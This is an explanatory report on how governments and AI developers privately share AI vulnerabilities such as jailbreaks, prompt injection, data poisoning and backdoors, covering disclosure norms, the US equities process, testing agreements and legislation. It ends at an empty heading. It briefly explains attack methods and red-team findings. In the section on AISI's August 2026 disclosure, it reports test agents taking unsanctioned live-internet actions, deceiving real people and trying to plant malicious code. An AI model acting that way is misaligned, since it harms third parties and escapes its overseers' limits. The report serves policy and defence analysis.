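# How governments share information about AI vulnerabilities that cannot be published

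## AI vulnerabilities, incidents and the government bodies that handle them

An AI vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, its safeguards or the software around it. Governments learn of these flaws when their staff test models, companies report them or intelligence services come across them. Publishing some of them would do harm because readers could exploit them the same day. Usually only the developer, the company that builds and runs the model, can fix the flaw, but the people at risk may live in several other countries. Officials and companies therefore share this information privately, within one country and sometimes across borders.

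Much of this information sharing is secret. The public can read reporting forms, glossaries, policy briefs and a few accounts by the bodies involved, but these reveal more about how information should be shared than about how it is shared in practice.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the work that AI security most needs, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The recommendations they flag as good for business mostly concern testing, auditing and the oversight of AI agents.

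### Vulnerabilities, incidents and capabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and it can exist for years without being exploited. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, whether or not anyone exploited a flaw. For example, a library's chatbot might show one reader's loans to another if someone words a question oddly. The chatbot has this vulnerability from the day it launches, but an incident occurs only when it reveals someone's loans. If the library's AI ordering assistant buys 400 chairs instead of 4, that is also an incident, even though no attacker was involved.

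The difference between a vulnerability and an incident affects what governments hear about, because reporting duties such as the one in Article 73 of the EU AI Act apply to incidents. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is usually voluntary. Incident reporting follows a defined event and goes one way, to an authority, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage as an incident unfolds. A flaw that nobody has yet misused will mostly fall outside incident reporting, so a government learns of it only if someone chooses to share it. The brief also argues for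 narrow definitions of a reportable incident, because broad ones make useful information harder to find. That may well be right, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports themselves.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference it records is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. It uses "flaw" as a broader term for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, written or unwritten. An official who asks a foreign partner for its list of vulnerabilities could therefore miss problems that the partner has filed as hazards.

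A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to attack computer networks. Unlike a vulnerability, it may exist even when every safeguard works. The two are connected because a way past the safeguards is only as serious as whatever the safeguards block. Developers can often repair a vulnerability by retraining the model or adding a filter, but they can rarely remove a capability as cleanly and mostly have to limit who gets access.

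People also use "AI vulnerability" loosely for software flaws that an AI model finds in someone else's code. If a model finds a memory error in a web browser's code, the error is a software vulnerability and the model's skill at finding it is a capability. Neither is an AI vulnerability, even if the same government office handles all three. The browser's maker has to fix the error, and the finder can use existing software security channels that long predate chatbots, including the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number.

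### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors

The British and American AI institutes share at least some published vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and staff from both institutes helped write it. Use of its terms is voluntary.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a children's reading assistant must never reveal how a story ends, a child could jailbreak it by asking for "a letter from the dragon, written the day after the last page" and learning the ending from the reply. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests, as the dragon's letter would if it also got round the assistant's other rules.

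Prompt injection works because applications combine trusted text, such as the designer's instructions, with untrusted text from elsewhere, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read later. For example, an attacker could hide a line in a recipe page telling AI assistants to praise the cook, so that an assistant summarising the page does so.

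In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. For example, someone uploads thousands of tulip photographs labeled "rose" to a public collection, and a model trained on that collection then misidentifies tulips.

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave as the attacker wishes, often planted through poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that, when added to any picture, makes the model give the label the attacker chose. Because the trigger has to be rare in normal use, ordinary testing tends to miss it.

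Some of these flaws are easier to share than others. A jailbreak is often just text, so a finder can email it and the recipient can test or misuse it within minutes. Confirming a backdoor may require access to the model's internals or training data, which a foreign government will seldom have. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws "universal", which can cause confusion because the word also describes a jailbreak that unlocks every subject on one model, even if it fails on others.

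### Threat intelligence and what a usable report contains

Threat intelligence is analysed information about vulnerabilities, attackers and their methods that a defender can act on. NIST's 2016 guide to sharing information on cyber threats defines threat information as anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker, and threat intelligence as threat information that someone has combined, interpreted or enriched to support decisions. For example, a log of 300 odd-looking prompts is threat information. It becomes threat intelligence when an analyst adds a note explaining that the prompts came from one group, that they defeat one version of one model, and that a particular filter stops them.

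The guide's typical clues, called indicators, only partly suit AI models. A file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) identifies one malicious file exactly, but an attacker can keep rewording a jailbreak. A useful report on a jailbreak therefore has to describe the method and the conditions under which it works.

Many forms for reporting AI flaws omit details that developers need to fix them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it (through a website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location, since local law may matter. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Recipients also said it was critical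 to know whether the finder had already gone public or was about to. Only two forms included this question, those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability coordination team at Carnegie Mellon University.

The table shows an example of an adequate report. Everything in the right-hand column is invented, including the developer, Marlow, and its model, Marlow 4.

| Part of the report | Invented example |
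|---|---|
| Affected model and version | Marlow 4, May release. Marlow 3 resists. |
| Access route and location | Paid programming interface, from Canada. Website untested. |
| Conditions | The user rewrites a request as a railway timetable, over three messages, with default settings. |
| Effect | Marlow 4 answers 41 of 50 questions that it otherwise refuses, across six subjects. |
| Evidence | Dated transcripts, with the dangerous parts of the answers cut out. |
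| Mitigation | Turning timetables back into plain sentences before the safety check blocks 38 of the 41. |
| Earlier disclosure | None. The finder plans a conference talk in 90 days. |
| Limits on use | Marlow may tell its home government's testers. Nobody may publish it or pass it further without the finder's consent. |

Senders often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels, to show how widely information may be shared. When a flaw makes a model produce child sexual abuse material, even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting forms warn finders about this.

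To test the claim, a defender most needs the rows on conditions and evidence, but an attacker would want them too. A sender can remove those rows to make a sanitised version that can be shared with more people, but the recipient then has to take the finding largely on trust.

### Who handles the information

Developers know the most about their own models. They can search their logs for earlier uses of a jailbreak, test it against internal versions, and change the model. They know much less about other developers' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* does state that its member firms have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks in confidence, but outsiders have no independent confirmation of this.

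AI institutes are government bodies that test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The institutes' staff know what they find in their own tests and what developers agree to show them, sometimes before a model's release. They do not have broad information about who is attacking whom. Both governments belong to a ten-member international network on AI evaluation. Its members have not yet settled what evaluators should and should not share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

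National cyber agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, defend their countries' networks. Their incident response teams take reports from victims, issue warnings and stay in contact with software makers and similar teams abroad. They see attacks on networks that an AI institute would not, but most of their experience is with conventional software. According to Longpre and colleagues, CISA and the CERT Coordination Center have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, but AI researchers are less aware of these organizations than software security people are. The CISA form in the survey covers only security incidents, so a jailbreak that nobody has used would not fit it.

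Intelligence services such as the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ collect information secretly, so they may be the only bodies able to tell that a hostile state is already using a given jailbreak. Unlike an AI institute, they may also want to keep a flaw secret so they can use it themselves. Their information on AI vulnerabilities is not public. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study wanted governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which suggests that companies now receive too little, though they may receive some.

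### The path of one report

Suppose a doctoral student discovers the timetable jailbreak and wants it fixed everywhere. Her report could stop at any of six points. The survey evidence relates to the first two. The other four are mostly inferred from the interests and secrecy rules of the bodies involved, since governments do not publish lists of what they have withheld.

1. The student has to reach Marlow. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know which channels existed, and developers often run two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Some finders give up and post the jailbreak on social media. Others find that it is out of scope: Google's vulnerability programme, for instance, accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack. Only 3 of the 12 systems let a finder stay anonymous.

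2. Marlow's engineers have to reproduce the flaw. If the student left out the version or the access route, they may fail and close the file. If they succeed, they may fix Marlow 4 and tell nobody, leaving other companies' models open to the same trick. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that one submission can go to many developers and agencies, but they leave measurement of its effect to future work.

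3. Marlow has to tell its home government. No harm has occurred, so there may be no duty to report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge, and Marlow's lawyers may fear all of these. The Forum's own channel would not force the matter, because the Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

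4. The home government's AI institute has to tell the right colleagues. Suppose the intelligence service recognises the timetable trick from a hostile group's messages. The report is now far more valuable, and it is also classified, because it would reveal what the service can read. The institute's testers may lose the right to discuss their own finding.

5. The home government has to tell a foreign one. Under originator control, a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of whoever supplied it, so officials need Marlow's agreement, and on the terms in the table the student's as well. They also have to trust the foreign government to keep the secret. They may settle for a sanitised version, such as a warning that some models mishandle requests in tabular form, which the foreign institute cannot test.

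6. The foreign government has to reach someone who can act. A hospital there runs its booking system on Marlow 4, and a local developer's model may have the same weakness. The officials who now know about the jailbreak cannot warn either of them without going back up the chain for permission, while the student's 90 days run down.

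## Why some AI vulnerabilities cannot be published

The student's 90-day wait follows a custom from ordinary software security called coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, and tells the public only after a fix or an agreed delay, which limits how long the flaw stays secret. The custom fits AI badly in several ways, and this is a large part of why governments hold information with no obvious date for publishing it.

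### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Someone who finds a flaw in a tax program reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company confirms the flaw, agrees with the finder on an embargo of a few months and writes a patch. Once customers can install the patch, the company publishes an advisory that explains the flaw and credits the finder. If several companies' products share the flaw, or the company ignores the finder, a coordinator can step in, as the CERT Coordination Center has done since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) presents the center as a model for AI because no single vendor can indefinitely suppress a finding reported there.

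The embargo gives the company time to fix the flaw, and the finder's freedom to publish when it ends gives the company a reason to do so. Publication still does some harm, because attackers also read advisories and look for customers who have not updated. The harm is tolerable as long as the company can fix the flaw, the fix reaches most users soon, and the flaw is in one product with an identifiable maker.

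### Why a jailbreak may have no complete fix

The maker of a tax program can usually correct the faulty code behind an attack and check that the attack no longer works. A language model has no line of code that forbids it to give away the end of a story. Its training makes it likely to refuse requests like those its trainers thought of, and a jailbreak is often a request they did not think of. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) identifies 31 classes of AI vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, often because they arise from how a model learns or from the make-up of its data. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) points out that existing schemes for sharing information assume that a patch or a changed setting will resolve a flaw.

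Developers can still do a lot to limit a jailbreak by retraining the model, adding filters or closing the accounts of people who use it. But once Marlow's filter catches timetables, the student could switch to a knitting pattern as the disguise, and a filter strict enough to catch every such disguise would also block requests for help with knitting.

People disagree about how much this limits developers in practice. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.) These claims could both be true, because blocking one class leaves undiscovered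 classes open. But fixes would then be a matter of degree, and someone would have to judge when to end the embargo on a mostly fixed jailbreak.

Delaying publication can be useful even without a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapt coordinated disclosure to dangerous capabilities, which a developer often cannot remove. They propose that a US government coordinator collect evidence of such capabilities and pass it to agencies that can prepare. In one of their scenarios, testers find before release that a model is good at cyber attacks, and the government and developers use that skill to strengthen critical infrastructure. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that is hard to fix would stay secret until the people at risk had taken precautions, whether or not it still worked.

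### Copies that nobody can patch

When a model runs on its developer's computers, a fix can reach users faster than a software patch because they don't have to install anything. When Marlow's engineers change the filter, everyone who uses Marlow 4 through the website gets the new filter at once.

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and run the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot fix the copies people already have. Ordinary software has the same problem with customers who never update, but they mostly endanger themselves. Someone who wants a jailbreak to work will keep the old copy of a model on purpose and may endanger others.

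Keeping a jailbreak secret gives limited protection when a model's weights are open, because anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and then needs no jailbreak. The flaws most worth keeping secret in open-weight models are probably those that hurt whoever runs the model, such as a weakness to prompt injection in a model that a clinic has downloaded to sort its letters. The clinic would gladly update, but the developer may not know that it has a copy. The only way to warn the clinic may be a public notice, which attackers can also read.

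### One jailbreak, several developers

Software companies also share flaws when they build on the same third-party code, and a coordinator can try to find out who uses that code. Coordinators can't trace a jailbreak this way, because whether it works on another developer's model depends on how training shaped the two models, and someone has to try it to find out. Once one developer has blocked the jailbreak, a detailed advisory would give attackers something to try on all the others. The embargo therefore has to last until the slowest developer is ready, and someone has to tell that developer about the jailbreak.

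Contracts can stop people who find a vulnerability from sharing it. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay people for finding jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these finders must sign non-disclosure agreements that do not clearly let them tell a second affected developer or a government. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic opened a new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. This channel requires no such agreement and lets finders alert other developers.

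Jailbreaks also lack standard identifiers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that model flaws should stay off the CVE list because problems such as adversarial prompts and poisoned data do not fit the list's definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has a stake in whether their flaws are listed. Without CVE numbers, two governments could each hold a report on the timetable jailbreak and not realise that both reports describe the same flaw.

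### Four reasons for secrecy

Governments may withhold information about a flaw to prevent misuse, to protect companies' secrets, to protect intelligence sources or to keep the flaw for their own use. Several of these reasons can apply to the same file, but each requires hiding different things from different people.

To prevent misuse, officials need to withhold only what would help an attacker, mostly the exact prompts and the dangerous answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that testing a model for a dangerous ability often means getting the model to use that ability, so a leaked test method could help an attacker do the same. Leaked results could also show hostile researchers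 where to look.

An institute may hold commercially confidential information whose release could harm a developer, such as test results for an unreleased model or an account of a break-in at the developer's offices. Thurnherr advises the British and American institutes against sharing either by default with the international network of institutes, partly because companies that lose trust in an institute may stop telling it anything the law does not require. Anthropic's weapons-related bounty programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms help developers' reputations more than they help the public. That seems right for most fixed flaws, although an old jailbreak can be a starting point for a new one.

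When the secret is an intelligence source, as with the hostile group's messages about the timetable trick, the flaw itself may be harmless or even public. A sanitised report published the morning after the messages could still give the source away by its timing. How often this keeps AI flaws secret is not public, so outsiders can only infer how much it matters.

A government may also want to exploit the flaw, for example by hiding a prompt injection in documents that a hostile army's AI assistant will read. The other reasons for secrecy usually allow the government to tell the developer something, but this one requires keeping the flaw secret from the developer and from any ally who might pass the information on. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, discussed this dilemma for ordinary software in a 2017 blog post. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities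 in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on the possible use of undisclosed flaws against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. Joyce considered weighing the risks and benefits a vital government responsibility.

Stockpiles can leak, however. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released top-secret attack tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported that attackers then carried out large cyberattacks in the United States and abroad using classified tools that the government had lost. It is not publicly known whether any government stockpiles flaws in AI models, but governments have an incentive to do so. China's rules requiring companies to report software flaws to the state raise the suspicion that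 it also stockpiles flaws.

### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for government use. The Obama administration set it up, and the first Trump administration published an unclassified charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. "Equities" are different agencies' interests in the decision. The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

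1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It notifies a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disseminating the information or restricting it.
2. Within one business day the secretariat alerts the other participating agencies and asks whether they have an interest at stake.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If one disagrees, it holds talks with the submitting agency within seven business days.
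4. If the talks fail, the agencies put options to the Equities Review Board, whose members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce. The board weighs the needs of defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. It seeks consensus and otherwise votes.
5. An agency with an interest at stake can contest the result through the National Security Council.
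6. If the decision is to disseminate, the submitting agency tells the product's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

The board also has options in between. It can give protective advice without revealing the flaw, limit the government's own use of it, inform the maker indirectly, or warn allied governments at a classified level. An ally may therefore know about a flaw that the maker does not know about.

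The charter makes exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with foreign or private partners that limit what the United States may disclose. The agency holding such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many exempt flaws there are. A classified annex contains the details. If Britain gave the United States a jailbreak on condition that it not be shared further, the board might never discuss whether to tell the developer. This respects originator control, but it also means that a flaw can bypass the usual review because of where it came from.

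The charter does not mention AI models. Its definition of a vulnerability, roughly an exploitable weakness in an information system or its components, seems broad enough to include a backdoor or a prompt injection. Jailbreaks may not qualify, because the charter excludes the misuse of available features to make a device work in non-standard ways, and a lawyer could describe a jailbreak in those terms. The charter also counts a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, so any flaw that a developer reports to the government would fall outside the process. The process would therefore cover only flaws that an agency discovers and the developer does not know about. Agencies may well submit some of these, but no public record shows whether they do.

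### The argument for restricted sharing and the case against it

The case for telling only a few people about a dangerous jailbreak rests mainly on three assumptions: attackers do not have it yet, the people told privately will use the time to fix it or prepare for it, and everyone else can trust their account of how serious the flaw was and what they did about it. If all three hold, restricted sharing protects the public better than publication does.

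Attackers may well have the jailbreak already. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. An attacker facing either of those models hardly needs the student's discovery. The other two models apparently resisted the same techniques better, so a working jailbreak for them would be much more useful to an attacker. Publication also helps most the attackers who lack the skill to find the jailbreak themselves. Secrecy therefore seems most useful for the best-defended models.

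Developers who are told about a vulnerability privately may also do nothing, because secrecy removes the public pressure to fix it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from responding, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers would then still face a deadline without the prompt being published, provided that the clearing house had some way to make them act.

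Trusting what developers and officials say about these vulnerabilities is harder to defend. Developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often using unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to understate it. A government could also exaggerate a flaw to justify restricting a product, or play one down to protect a major domestic company. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have published a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but it helps only if outsiders have enough information to apply it.

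Few people argue for publishing a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call open disclosure of a powerful jailbreak unsafe, and would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They want finders to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay, and to tell governments and other affected developers. This would address much of the complaint about pressure. It would be less useful to outsiders who want to check a claim, because a general description gives them nothing to test.

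### What AISI published in August 2026

AISI also had to decide how much to disclose about a failure of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had begun to target real people. This was an AI incident rather than a vulnerability that someone had exploited.

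AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which was public by 5 August, records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledges that it contributed to the incident by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' cyber filters, misconfiguring some task prompts and having no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

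As Out-Law News noted, AISI also released a 35-page technical report, which includes the exact prompt in an appendix. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, contrasts this with what OpenAI and Anthropic had released about their own incidents. After reading the prompt, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, and readers can check that conclusion against the same text.

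The project and the people involved remain unnamed. A diagram from the technical report that Willison (2026) describes replaces account names with labels, masks the agent's search term and summarises the model's reasoning. None of the four reasons for secrecy explains the missing names well; AISI was probably protecting the privacy of people its agents had deceived. The omissions also make it harder for outsiders to find what remains of the public record. AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this happened, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users. It also contacted "other affected parties", which it did not name. A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists CAISI among the bodies that AISI brought in. This is plausible, but the comment is weak evidence that the two governments exchanged details.

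Outsiders must take some of AISI's claims on trust. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, a search that outsiders cannot repeat. AISI declined interview requests for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In that article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the disclosure the right decision.

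AISI later widened access somewhat. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic analysed the full transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted ones. The paper quotes some of the models' unsummarised reasoning, with placeholders for names and for the test network's code name. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. This lets METR check claims that the public cannot, although AISI chose METR as the reviewer.

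AISI could publish this much because the details were of little use to attackers. Fake accounts and phishing emails are well-known techniques, and AISI could itself apply the main remedies, tighter network controls and live monitoring. If the same staff had found a universal jailbreak, they would have needed to withhold the prompt, which in this case they printed in an appendix.

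## How governments learn of flaws from AI developers

AISI could decide for itself what to publish in August because its own staff had found the failure in testing. A government that learns of a flaw through a developer often has less freedom to publish, since the developer may have set conditions on the access or the information. Governments learn of flaws from developers by testing models under agreements, receiving voluntary reports and requiring reports by law.

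### What OpenAI and Anthropic showed the testers

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes the agreements as giving the institute access to new models before and after release. Both companies also work with the UK's AISI. The two companies published the fullest accounts of what the testers saw in posts on 12 September 2025.

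According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for danger. OpenAI disabled its system for banning suspicious accounts and selectively turned off other defences so that AISI could test the parts separately. The teams met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Meanwhile, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

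Real attackers would not have had this help. OpenAI points out that the access let AISI find failures that outsiders would struggle to find. Towards the end of the testing, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms. A foreign official who heard only that AISI had beaten the safeguards would therefore overestimate the danger. To judge such a finding, a second government has to know which defences were switched off, which requires information about OpenAI's product as well as the flaw.

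Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterwards. They had access to models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and to documents on how the safeguards work. They could also see the classifiers' scores live, so they knew at once whether an attack was getting closer to succeeding. At critical points they were in touch with Anthropic daily.

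The testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. Most of the attacks disguised harmful text or fed the classifiers misleading information. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because patching that exploit alone would have left the wider weakness in place. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. This system is probably more sensitive than any single jailbreak it produces.

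Anthropic also gave the testers its records of vulnerabilities it already knew about. A government can therefore learn through a testing agreement about flaws that its own staff never found.

### What the agreements allow the institutes to pass on

Neither company's post states the confidentiality terms, nor does AISI's short companion piece, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It is therefore unclear from these sources whether AISI may share a finding with GCHQ, whether CAISI may share one with a third government, or when any restriction ends. AISI says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. It could help a developer by reporting findings only to that developer, but helping governments requires sharing at least some findings with other officials, perhaps in summary.

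The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, evidently exchange some information. In 2024 NIST planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their models in close collaboration with the British institute, and it later wrote that CAISI had completed its 2025 evaluations in partnership with AISI. Either the agreements permit this exchange or the companies consented to it separately. None of these accounts mentions passing findings to anyone else abroad.

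Testing arrangements are voluntary, so an institute that wants to test the next model has a strong reason to keep to the developer's terms, even when sharing a finding would help an ally.

Developers also have to consider who CAISI reports to. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. A company that agreed to open its safeguards to a technical body might now want to ask whether the White House sees its test results, though the request does not mean that it does.

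### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Companies can also volunteer what they know. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information with one another. The first category is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. The second is threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, including who may be behind the attempts. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

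The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, including better threat detection, model testing and preparation for incidents. All nine concern safety and security, and none is regulatory enforcement. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep them within competition law, which limits how closely rivals can coordinate.

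The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) said that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum has since cited one product of the sharing, guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. This is more specific than the Forum's general claim of success, but it still comes from the Forum.

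No government is a party to the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with "government partners", so six companies could tell each other about a jailbreak without any government official learning of it. The Forum also warns against systems in which sharing a finding creates a duty to report it.

### CISA's playbook and the 2015 Act

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, invites companies to send the agency information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities. The main channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. The playbook's checklist includes the model's name and version, the prompt an attacker used and the response that shows the attack worked. Companies should submit non-public demonstrations through a separate encrypted web form. CISA analyses and anonymises what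 it receives, and may pass it to companies, other agencies and international partners within the limits set by the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label. CISA therefore does not have to ask later for permission to share a report with foreign governments, because the company can decide this when it sends the report.

The playbook does not cover "AI safety topics", including risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells companies to handle them through their own procedures. It clearly covers a prompt injection that steals files through an office assistant, but it may not cover the student's timetable jailbreak if the jailbreak makes Marlow 4 give advice on poisons.

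Companies that use this channel rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets them share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government even where other laws would forbid it. The Act exempts this information from disclosure under freedom of information requests and restricts regulators' use of it for enforcement. It also protects companies from liability when they share through the official process. Information about AI gets these protections only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

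It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a threat indicator under the Act. The term covers methods of defeating a security control, but the Act defines security controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and their information. Marlow's lawyers could argue that its safety filter is such a control. A plaintiff's lawyer could answer that a chatbot explaining poisons is working normally as a computer system, and that nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything.

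The Act has also expired twice, during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a provision in the House's defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations support the provision. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

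Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards a vote on a package that may include the defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the text. With eight days left before the protections were due to expire, a company deciding whether to send CISA a report could not tell whether they would still exist when its next report was ready.

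### The clearinghouse and the planned AI centre

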